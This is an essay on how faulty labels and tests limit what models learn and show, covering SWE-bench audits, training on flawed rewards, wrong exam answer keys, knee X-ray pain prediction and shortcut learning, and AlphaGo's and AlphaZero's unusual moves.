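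A wide test checks for changes that the problem doesn't describe. In an example from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer fixed three faults in one function, but the problem describes only one of them. Models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI picked these problems because a strong model kept failing them, which proved a useful but rough sign of faulty problems. Reviewers found no material fault in 56 of the 138 problems (about 40%), so the model's own errors may well have caused those failures. Always trusting the model over the tests when they persistently disagreed would have been wrong in many of those cases.

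The faulty tests are mostly format omissions. An engineer who reads the pylint issue can see that the function's name does not matter and would recognize a working alternative if shown one, but the test could not accept a correct solution that used another name. Thinking of the alternatives in advance is harder than recognizing them. Three developers had looked at each of these problems in 2024, and none had reported a serious fault.

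A model can also pass a narrow test because it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. An equally good solution that used a different name would have failed. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

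### Checking the problems that models solve

OpenAI audited only the problems that o3 often failed, so its 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16% of the 500, and the 362 it did not audit may contain more.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 problems by giving two language models the issue and tests for each one and asking whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 problems, or 23%. Among problems that earlier evidence had sorted, both answered no for 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those considered fine. In one problem that both flagged, a Django form crashed if someone entered an enormous year. The test requires the repaired form to return "0-0-0", although the issue does not say what the form should return.

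Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 patches that the original tests had rejected, of which 61% now passed. Looser tests let more patches through even when the originals were fair, so they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches those tests had rejected then passed. Most of the patches they sampled from that 29% fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper bound on the share of patches that the flagged tests had wrongly rejected. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the flagging and the loosening are not independent.

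Four problems that this check counted as fine show why failures alone are a poor guide to whether tests are faulty. Both judges flagged these problems because the tests required one particular choice, such as an exact error message, and would reject any alternative. Nearly all of the best models still passed, apparently because they made the same choice as the developer.

An audit of failures also misses wrong patches that passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that writes additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. The added tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. One Django problem required the code to convert a password to text before passing it to another program. The original test only used passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Extra tests can also be too strict, so some of the 2,184 rejected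 patches may have been acceptable.

The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a study by the research organization METR, in which four developers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for projects they maintain. They would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. Many of these rejections were for problems such as poor style rather than wrong answers, but "a meaningful chunk" were for basic functional errors. The developers approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted, and METR adjusted its results for this.

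### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public problems. Its makers had tried to prevent unfair tests by adding a list of requirements to each problem.

The next day, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems, which could find tests that were too lenient as well as tests that were too strict. Lenient tests were the most common fault. One problem asked that people be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked this. Another test would fail a model that wrote the correct code. A developer had written an "is not one of" check that behaved exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark took its tests from before anyone fixed the bug.

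OpenAI later did its own audit, published in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious problems. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

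*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the problems and discarded 89. More than half of these had defects in the grading software or its environment. Another 141 tested for something the instructions left out. In one, a program had to list the applications on a Mac, including some whose names it could not read. Two models followed the instructions and reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample`.

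Dan and colleagues looked for faulty problems in two ways. A model compared each problem's instructions with its tests, and a person reviewed what it flagged. Strong models also attempted every problem, and another model judged whether a faulty problem had caused each failure. The attempts exposed 39 faulty problems that the comparison had missed. Some faults are hard to notice until the tests reject a reasonable solution, so a capable student can be useful even when its supervisor understands the subject well.

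To repair an instruction, an engineer added the missing requirement. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original problem nor its solution, then had to write code that passed the tests, working from the new text. The best system now solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining problems.

These repairs made the grading fairer without widening the range of answers that the tests accept. The Mac instructions now say to remove `.app`, so a model that keeps it is wrong. This works well for comparing models. A developer who hopes a model will find a better solution than the original also needs tests that would accept it.

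Newer benchmarks have unclear instructions too. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 problems in the DeepSWE benchmark had at least one requirement that was missing from the instructions and ignored by most of the models that passed the official tests.

### Training on faulty tests

Developers also use hidden tests to train models, and a faulty test can change what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues studied SWE-Gym, a collection of training problems built much like SWE-bench. Their model attempted each problem eight times and received a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The training method, GRPO, compares the attempts at each problem and makes the better ones more likely. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

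Two AI systems looked for tests that rejected correct fixes. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected a reasonable alternative fix that one of them had written. Of the 2,001 problems they judged, 55% had such a test. Two of the researchers independently checked 45 of the requirements that the systems had flagged, without seeing the verdicts. For 33 of these, both researchers found that neither the issue nor the existing code established the requirement.

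In a set of 512 training problems, 74% of those the model had never solved contained a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This supports OpenAI's use of repeated failure as a sign that a test may be faulty. However, the never-solved problems with faulty tests had little influence on training because almost every attempt at them scored zero. They accounted for under 1% of the groups of attempts from which the model could learn, compared with 19.5% for faulty problems that the model sometimes solved.

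One of these asked for a change to pandas, a data-analysis library, to discourage a certain kind of input. The issue did not specify the warning's wording, but the test required the original developer's exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and passed, while four others failed only the wording test. The average reward was 1/4, so the two passing attempts were 3/4 above average and the other six were 1/4 below. GRPO therefore made the developer's sentence more likely and made four attempts less likely even though their only detected fault was different wording.

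Zhang and colleagues then trained models on a set of 512 problems that had passed their audit, matched in difficulty to the original set.

| Training problems | Score on held-out SWE-bench Verified problems | Score on SWE-bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved problems replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

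Training on the audited problems produced the better model on both benchmarks, while replacing the never-solved problems gave no consistent gain. Each trained model's score is an average of only three runs, and some runs on the original problems beat some on the audited ones. The two sets also did not contain all the same problems, so the gain may not come entirely from removing bad rewards.

Some rewards in the audited set were still wrong, because about a quarter of the distinct patches that passed had broken something the tests did not cover. Adding tests that caught a quarter of these patches did not detectably change the scores on the two benchmarks. But those benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so their scores could not show whether the model was writing fewer of them.

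### Wrong keys to hard questions

Exams for AI models, including those written by specialists, have similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many subjects, and found wrong answers, faulty explanations and questions with several valid readings. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

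Another question in that review used a formula for how long a material lasts under repeated stress. The formula required a maximum number of cycles, and the official answer assumed ten million. One million is an equally standard choice, but a model that used it would be marked wrong.

Disagreement between models and the key can help here too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers testing models on statistics exams rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. They found two wrong answers in the key to a high-school exam. Most of the other questions the models did badly on were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question the models could not see.

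Both mistakes in the high-school key were labelling errors, so correcting each one meant changing a letter. The question about repeated stress needs either a second accepted answer or a sentence specifying which value to assume.

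## Knee X-rays and what the expert grading scale misses

Researchers can sometimes replace an expert's labels with a record of what happened to the patient, instead of correcting them. Osteoarthritis of the knee, a gradual breakdown of the joint, is a well-documented case. Radiologists grade it from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe disease) and depends on signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. The scale's makers developed it in the 1950s on white British patients.

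The grade is a poor guide to pain. Some people with badly damaged knees feel almost no pain, while others with a grade of 0 feel a lot. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress or isolation might make the same damage hurt more, or these patients might have worse knees in ways the grade does not record. Treatment depends on which explanation is right, because surgery and physiotherapy can help only with causes inside the knee.

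### Training on patients' reports

In 2021, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues tested the second explanation by changing the labels. They used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Their data covered 4,172 patients and 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Every observation included an X-ray, a radiologist's grade and a pain score from a questionnaire the patient filled in, on a scale from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain).

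They trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray. They set aside 1,295 patients, with 11,320 observations, and did not analyse them until the design was final. The network still learned something from radiologists, because it was also trained to predict the grade and 18 other features that they score. But its main target was the pain that patients reported, and in the test it received only the image.

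In the held-out group, Black patients' scores averaged 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Pierson and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much of the gap remained between patients with the same grade, and between patients with the same network prediction. They did the same for income and education.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same network prediction |
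|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% explained) | 6.1 (43% explained) |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

The 43% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 56%. The network was much better at explaining the gap between groups than at predicting an individual's pain. Its predictions explained 16% of the variance in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. Kelli Allen, who studies racial differences in arthritis pain and had no part in the work, said in The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis* that X-rays are "never going to map on perfectly with the pain experience".

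The new information came from changing the source of the labels. Pierson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades, and it explained 87% of the variance in them. Even a perfect copy of the grades would explain only 10% of the variance in pain and 9% of the racial gap, however many graded X-rays it was trained on. Unlike the lung clinic, Pierson and colleagues did not need a new measurement, because the X-rays already contained information about pain that the grades left out.

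The network, using only X-rays, explained more than expert scores from MRI, a better instrument. About 22% of the observations came with an MRI scan that radiologists had scored for damage to cartilage, bone and other tissue. For these knees, a summary of the MRI scores explained 14% of the variance in pain and 2% of the racial gap, while the network explained 20% and 52%. The summary reduced each scan to ten yes-or-no answers, so it may have lost some of what the radiologists recorded.

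The reduction in the racial gap also depended on which patients were in the training set. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Other networks were trained on sets of the same size that kept the Black patients and left out some of the others. On average, they reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did.

### Beans, beer and the clinic

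A network trained on outcomes can find a real feature of the knee that experts have overlooked, but it can also learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the labels in one dataset for reasons unrelated to what is being studied. A group at Dartmouth investigated both possibilities using X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative.

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) first built their own pain network in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*. Using about 53,000 knee images, it explained 0.14 of the variance in pain. Of 710 knees with a grade of 0 and significant pain, the network identified 404 as painful. That result is less impressive because the network also wrongly flagged 39% of knees below a slightly different pain threshold. The researchers had cropped each image to a square around the joint, partly to remove marks peculiar to individual clinics, but they could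 not say what the network was using to identify pain.

Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, then trained a network to identify the clinic where each X-ray was taken, and it was right more than 95% of the time. They also found that patients and their outcomes differed considerably between clinics, so a network could use the clinic as a shortcut to predict almost anything about a patient.

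Suppose two clinics have equal numbers of patients, and 70% of patients avoid refried beans at one and 40% at the other. Without any information about diet, a network that recognizes the clinic and gives everyone there the more common answer will be right 70% of the time at the first and 60% at the second, or 65% overall.

Later in 2024, the group published a demonstration of this kind in *Scientific Reports*. They trained networks on more than 25,000 X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. ZME Science reports success rates of 63% for beans and 73% for beer. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers wrote that the networks were "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer". The cues the networks used included differences between X-ray machines and their locations. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays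 of your knees show if you drink beer* adds that a network could also learn the year of an X-ray, and that removing such cues had little success because the networks found others.

Pain is a more plausible target than beans, since knee damage can cause it and even the crude grade predicts it to some extent. But given the bean result, a model that predicts pain from these X-rays is weak evidence of an overlooked feature in the knee. The case for such a feature depends on the checks that Pierson and colleagues ran.

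### Which checks could expose a shortcut

Several of the checks use a slope, the average change in a patient's reported score for each one-point change in the network's prediction. Without controls, the slope was 0.94. If the predictions worked only because they reflected some other trait, controlling for that trait would bring the slope close to zero.

| Check | Result | Shortcuts it could expose | Shortcuts it could miss |
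|---|---|---|---|
| Sort predictions into five bins, like the grades | Explained 0.15 of variance in pain, against 0.10 for the grade | None | All |
| Control for race, income and education | Slope of 0.83 | A prediction based only on these traits | A prediction based partly on them |
| Map the parts of the image that matter | Published example centred on the joint | Marks near the edge of the image | Differences in how machines show the joint |
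| Control for clinic, visit and personal details | Slope of 0.77 | A prediction based only on the clinic | Different machines within a clinic |
| Test on a clinic left out of training | Explained 0.13 of variance on average, against 0.10 for the grade | Cues peculiar to certain clinics | Cues common to all clinics |
| Control for 19 features that radiologists score | Slope of 0.95 | None | All |

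The five bins tested a different possibility, that the network did better than the grade only because it gave finer scores. Finer scores were not the only reason, and the binned scores matched the grades just 49% of the time. A network that recognized clinics would also pass this test, because binning preserves large differences between clinics.

Together, the 19 known features explained 73% of the variance in the network's predictions, but controlling for them left the slope almost unchanged. Pierson and colleagues concluded that the network had information about pain beyond what radiologists already measure. But a shortcut such as recognizing the make of the X-ray machine would give the same result, because radiologists don't score that either. Also, for patients who never reached grade 2 in either knee, nobody had scored most features other than the grade and the narrowing of the joint,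 and the researchers entered zeros for the missing scores. Some of the apparently new information could therefore come from mild signs that a radiologist would recognize.

To map which parts of an image mattered, the researchers covered one small region at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. In their published example, the most important regions were in and around the joint. Such a map would expose a network that relied on a clinic's marker in the corner of the image, but according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, the bean network came with maps too, and they were misleading. A network can also rely on the wrong feature within the right region. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) found that networks diagnosing glaucoma from the optic disc, the part of the eye that doctors examine, were sensitive to the disc's apparent size, which is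 not by itself a sign of the disease.

Their tests on chest X-rays suggest a stricter version of this check. Networks trained on whole images did better when the researchers blanked out the lungs than when they left only the lungs visible. Some of the conditions can appear outside the lungs, so this does not prove that every network used a shortcut. Nobody appears to have reported the equivalent test for the pain network, which would blank out the whole joint.

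Of the six checks, testing on a new clinic best addresses the Dartmouth group's main worry. Everyone in the test attended the same clinic, so recognizing it could not help the network tell one patient from another. A network that predicted bean eating by recognizing the clinic would have failed this test. Pierson and colleagues tested on each of the five sites in turn, and the network did better than the grade every time. On average it explained 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade.

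But some shortcuts come from the patients themselves or occur at every hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns that networks may find the same misleading cues in outside data, so a network that succeeds at another hospital may still be relying on them. Race is the most important such cue in the knee study. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that networks can recognize a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans, which researchers had not known was possible.

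Controlling for race does not fully solve this problem. Suppose Black patients' scores are 10 points worse on average, and damage visible on the X-ray accounts for 2 of those points. The network learns to measure the damage, but it also detects race and lowers its prediction by 3 points for every Black patient. Its average predictions for the two groups differ by 5 points, so controlling for its predictions removes half of the gap, although the damage accounts for only a fifth of it. This network would pass the check, because within each group its predictions still follow the damage.

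The network trained without Black patients is therefore useful evidence. It could not have learned from its training data that Black patients report more pain, yet it reduced the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Training on diverse patients reduced the gap further, which Pierson and colleagues attribute to the network learning more about Black patients' knees. Some of that further reduction could come from the network recognizing race, and their checks cannot separate the two explanations. So the evidence for an overlooked cause in the knee is fairly good, but the 43% may overstate how much of the gap it explains.

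*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a more direct approach, in which researchers vary how strongly a network encodes a trait such as age and see whether its behaviour changes. They could do the same with race or clinic in a network that predicts pain. But the method works only for traits that somebody has thought of and recorded, and a shortcut can itself be an unconceived alternative.

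### Looking for the feature

Pierson and colleagues could not say which features of the knee their network used. In Health Imaging's *AI sees pain points in x-rays radiologists can’t, particularly in Black patients*, the radiologist Judy Gichoya suggested that it might be using something radiologists already see but interpret wrongly. The grades have a format omission if radiologists know about a feature but the scale has no place for it, and a conceptual omission if nobody has described the feature.

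In *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used MRI scans of 567 patients from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to try to identify structures related to pain. They trained a network to predict pain and mapped the regions that most influenced its predictions. A radiologist then examined 421 knees where the map pointed mainly to one abnormality. Fluid or inflammation in the joint was the most common, at 30.9%, followed by cartilage loss at 30.6% and damage to the meniscus, a pad of cartilage between the bones, at 23.5%.

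An earlier MRI study with a similar method had found fluid or inflammation in the highlighted regions of about 86% of the knees it predicted correctly. The figures are hard to compare because the later study left out knees where the map was unclear or pointed to several abnormalities. In both studies, a radiologist identified what was in each region, which limited the answers to abnormalities that radiologists already recognize. A radiologist would probably have recorded a new feature next to a patch of worn cartilage as cartilage loss.

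*Nomograms Based on X-Ray Radiomics for Predicting Pain Progression in Knee Osteoarthritis* (2026) uses a different method, radiomics, which turns an image into a list of measurements with set definitions, such as the coarseness of its texture. This makes it easier to tell what a prediction depends on, but the method can only use measurements that somebody has already defined.

The findings also need testing on other patients, since Pierson's group, the Dartmouth group, and Zhao and colleagues all used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative. *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* (2024) describes a suitable collection of 503,261 X-rays from 83,011 patients, 40.4% of them African American, with pain scores and records of later procedures. Chavoshi (2025) used 33,138 of these images, each with a pain score recorded within a week of the X-ray, to compare how well four kinds of network capture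 pain-related features. No one appears to have published a repeat of the racial-gap analysis outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative.

The original study includes some evidence beyond the pain scores used for training. Patients predicted to have worse pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, even after the researchers controlled for their pain at the start. Their X-ray grades also worsened slightly more. Neither result rules out a shortcut, because a patient's clinic and income can also affect later health.

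Surgery could provide a stronger independent check. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that considers knee replacement for patients with severe pain and severe disease. When they measured disease by the network's prediction instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They had no data on how the additional patients would fare after surgery. If surgery relieved more pain in patients with low grades whose knees the network rated as severe than in similar patients whose knees it rated as mild, this would be evidence that the network had found a treatable problem in the knee.

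### Can old labels lead to a new concept?

Even if the network did find a new feature, people chose the pain score as its target and defined the questions behind that score. Some philosophers think such choices limit how new a machine's results can be. Heather Champion reconstructs their argument in *Strong Novelty Regained*. They hold that a result is strongly novel only if it changes the concepts scientists use for a phenomenon. A model designed with existing concepts will not lead to much conceptual change, they argue, so using those concepts in its labels prevents strong novelty.

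Champion attributes versions of this argument to Emanuele Ratti and Florian Boge. Ratti holds that biologists have to use existing biological concepts to label their training examples, or to interpret the groups that a program finds without labels. Boge worries more that deep learning may discover a pattern and that, without background theory, nobody will understand what it means.

Champion replies that identifying something is different from explaining it. Seismologists could label where aftershocks had followed an earthquake without understanding why they occurred there. A network trained on those labels predicted aftershock locations much better than the leading theories did, scoring 0.849 compared with 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers then found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all of the variation in the network's predictions. Labels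 based on an old concept had led people to a better account of aftershocks.

Champion also points out that a label can record an outcome, as the pain scores do. A patient can report that climbing stairs hurts without having any theory of arthritis, so the label does not commit the network to one. A Kellgren–Lawrence grade does commit the network to a theory, because it contains a judgment about which signs of disease matter. Champion's reply is therefore more convincing for outcome labels than for expert grades, although even an outcome label leaves out whatever the questionnaire does not cover.

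The knee study has so far produced a weaker kind of novelty than a new concept. Champion uses the term "blindness reduction" for results that make people less uncertain about whether an idea is useful, with the aftershock network as one example. The pain network did something similar by providing evidence that X-rays contain information about pain that the grading scale misses. Boge's worry still applies, because nobody has yet turned that information into a feature that radiologists could look for.

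Champion describes a method that might help, developed by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who was also one of Pierson's co-authors. They trained a model to predict, partly from mug shots, whether judges would jail defendants before trial. They then generated pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except for the predicted chance of detention, and asked people without relevant expertise to describe the difference. The answers included "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", both associated with release. Another group rated real mug shots for these features, and their ratings confirmed the link with the model's predictions.

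Researchers could do the same with pairs of artificial knee X-rays that differ mainly in predicted pain. If the images in a pair differed in contrast or sharpness, the network would probably be relying on which machine took the X-ray. If they differed in the shape or texture of the bone, radiologists could score that feature in real patients and test whether it predicts pain at a hospital whose X-rays the network had never used.

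## Go and chess moves that experts took for mistakes

Labels taken from expert play in a board game can represent any legal move, but they may include almost no examples of strong moves that experts would not seriously consider. A program can look for such moves by playing against itself, because the rules determine who has won without relying on anyone's opinion.

The best-known example comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and won four. In game two, it played a move that commentators took for a mistake but later admired. It also played several moves in game four that looked like mistakes and were in fact mistakes.

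### How AlphaGo chose its moves

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 options at each, so no computer can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how two kinds of neural network narrowed the search. A policy network gives each possible move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) explains how the developers trained these networks.

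AlphaGo's policy network first learned to imitate strong players by predicting about 30 million of their moves from an online server, so the players were its supervisors and their moves were the labels. On its own, this network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program that rarely beat the best amateurs.

The developers then improved the network through self-play. It played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Suppose the network tries an unusual move in 1% of games and wins 60% of those, compared with half of the others. Over many games, self-play will make the move more common, while imitation would keep it at the rate people play it. After self-play, the network beat Pachi 85% of the time.

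This improved network played another 30 million games against itself. The value network learned to predict the result of each game from one position in it, with no human judgments of those positions.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. It repeatedly followed a line of play several moves ahead and scored the position it reached, using the value network and a quick simulated game. It then updated the average result of each move along that line. To choose which move to try next, it compared the moves on this quantity:

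average result + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the move's probability according to the network trained on human games. N is the number of trials from the current position so far, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with moves that people often play and turns to rarer ones if it runs long enough. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

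### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in game two. Its move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. In a shoulder hit, a player places a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone to limit the opponent's growing position. The technique was familiar, but hardly anyone would have used it there. The network trained on human games gave the move a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37, in its second game against Lee Sedol, was a mistake. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then advised its developers, was also puzzled. After about ten seconds, he saw how the move worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating in English, called it "creative" and "unique". Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

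Later judgments have been even more favourable. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, said the move went against all conventional teaching. AlphaGo's developer, Google DeepMind (2026), calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Not every expert agreed. The professional player An Younggil admired the move but called Lee's answer "exquisite", and thought control of the game changed hands several times afterwards.

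Imitation alone would almost never have produced move 37. A program that always played the most probable human move would never choose it, and one that picked moves at random according to their probabilities would choose it once in 10,000 such positions. Training on more human games would not help, because the program would only get better at predicting that people don't play there.

But the probability was not zero, so the search could still reach the move. Suppose c is 5, results run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, untried moves start with an average of 0, and the favourite move averages 0.1. The bonus for an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is 0.0005 × √N, which reaches 0.1 after 40,000 trials. The search tries the move soon after that, and the results increasingly determine how often it returns. The search found move 37 this way, using scores that came largely from self-play.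 The clinic's program could not have recovered like this because it gave cancer a probability of exactly zero.

AlphaGo might not have chosen the same move every time. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that randomness entered the system in several places.

### Game four

Three days later, AlphaGo was ahead by roughly ten points midway through game four, according to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*. Lee then wedged a white stone into the centre of the board with move 78. Gu Li, another leading professional, said he had not foreseen it and called it a "divine move".

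AlphaGo answered badly with move 79, when it still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate fell sharply at move 87, and AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves between then and move 101. Lee was ahead by move 92, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Google put the probability of Lee's move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. This may explain why AlphaGo handled it so poorly. The search also used the network trained on human games to anticipate an opponent's replies, so it would have spent little effort on a reply that people so rarely play. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for a Go website, similarly suggested that the search had discarded the line of play that mattered. If so, Lee's move exposed a gap that AlphaGo had inherited from its human supervisors.

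AlphaGo Zero, a later version, learned entirely from self-play. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* reports that it beat an older version 100–0 after three days of training. Its design had also changed in other ways, so the score does not show how much training on human games had limited AlphaGo.

### Telling a good strange move from a bad one

The people watching in Seoul could not have judged the quality of these moves by how unusual they were. Move 37 was good and very rare, but a program playing badly also makes moves that no expert would choose.

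AlphaGo's own estimate of its winning chances was more useful, though only the developers could follow it during play. In game two, it favoured AlphaGo from about the midpoint, when professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. In game four, the falling estimate would have been a reason to distrust the moves from 87 onwards, but it gave no warning about move 79, which started the trouble.

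Experts could also ask whether a strange move had a purpose, as Fan Hui did with move 37, but a clever observer can find a purpose for almost anything. Later in game two, AlphaGo's move 167 looked like a blatant mistake, and An suggested that such a move might be better understood as a "declaration of victory". An had good reason to think so, because AlphaGo was built to maximize its chance of winning and not its margin. It would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. But one could excuse nearly any weak move the same way if the program seemed to be ahead, including move 79.

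The game's result was independent of the experts' opinions, but it is weak evidence about any one move. Game two had 211 moves, and AlphaGo could have won it despite a poor one. AlphaGo also won game five, after making what DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called a "bad mistake" early on. Lee's win in game four may make his move 78 look better than it was. That June, Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, said a corrected version of the program would answer the move properly and keep its lead.

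Analysis by a stronger program is usually better evidence, because the program can try the alternatives from the same position and play each one out many times. This helps separate a sound move from one that worked only because the opponent replied badly. A stronger program may still have gaps of its own. AlphaGo, for example, had just beaten Lee in three straight games when it mishandled his move 78.

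### Finding chess concepts that people lack

An expert learns little from a single surprising move unless the idea behind it applies elsewhere. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely from self-play. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network.

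To look for patterns missing from human play, Schut and colleagues fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and a similar set from grandmasters' games. They recorded the activations, the numbers the network calculates on the way to its answer, and counted the independent directions in which they varied. In one late layer, they counted 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters' games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contained patterns missing from the human games, but not that those patterns were useful.

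They then searched for individual concepts, starting with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% against the other. These disagreements probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, the search produced a line of play that AlphaZero rated best and others that it rated worse. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, one for each activation, that would give the best line a higher weighted total at every step. For example, suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the best line and (2, 3, 4) in a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 3. The method favoured solutions with few nonzero weights, to keep each concept simple. It could also find concepts that a good plan avoids, by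 reversing the comparison.

This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

**Teachability.** Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same weights separated good lines from worse ones. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Training on a concept's positions helped much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

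The novelty filter compared how closely each remaining concept could be rebuilt from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match regardless of how many patterns were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would have survived both filters.

The novelty filter shows that a concept is hard to build from patterns in human play, but it doesn't show that nobody has thought of it. Players may consider an idea and reject it, and their games would not record this.

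One of the surviving concepts was to provoke a small weakness in preparation for a later sacrifice. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to advance a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. Strong chess players know each part of this plan but would not normally combine the parts this way, much as strong Go players knew the shoulder hit but would not have used it at move 37.

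### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

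| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
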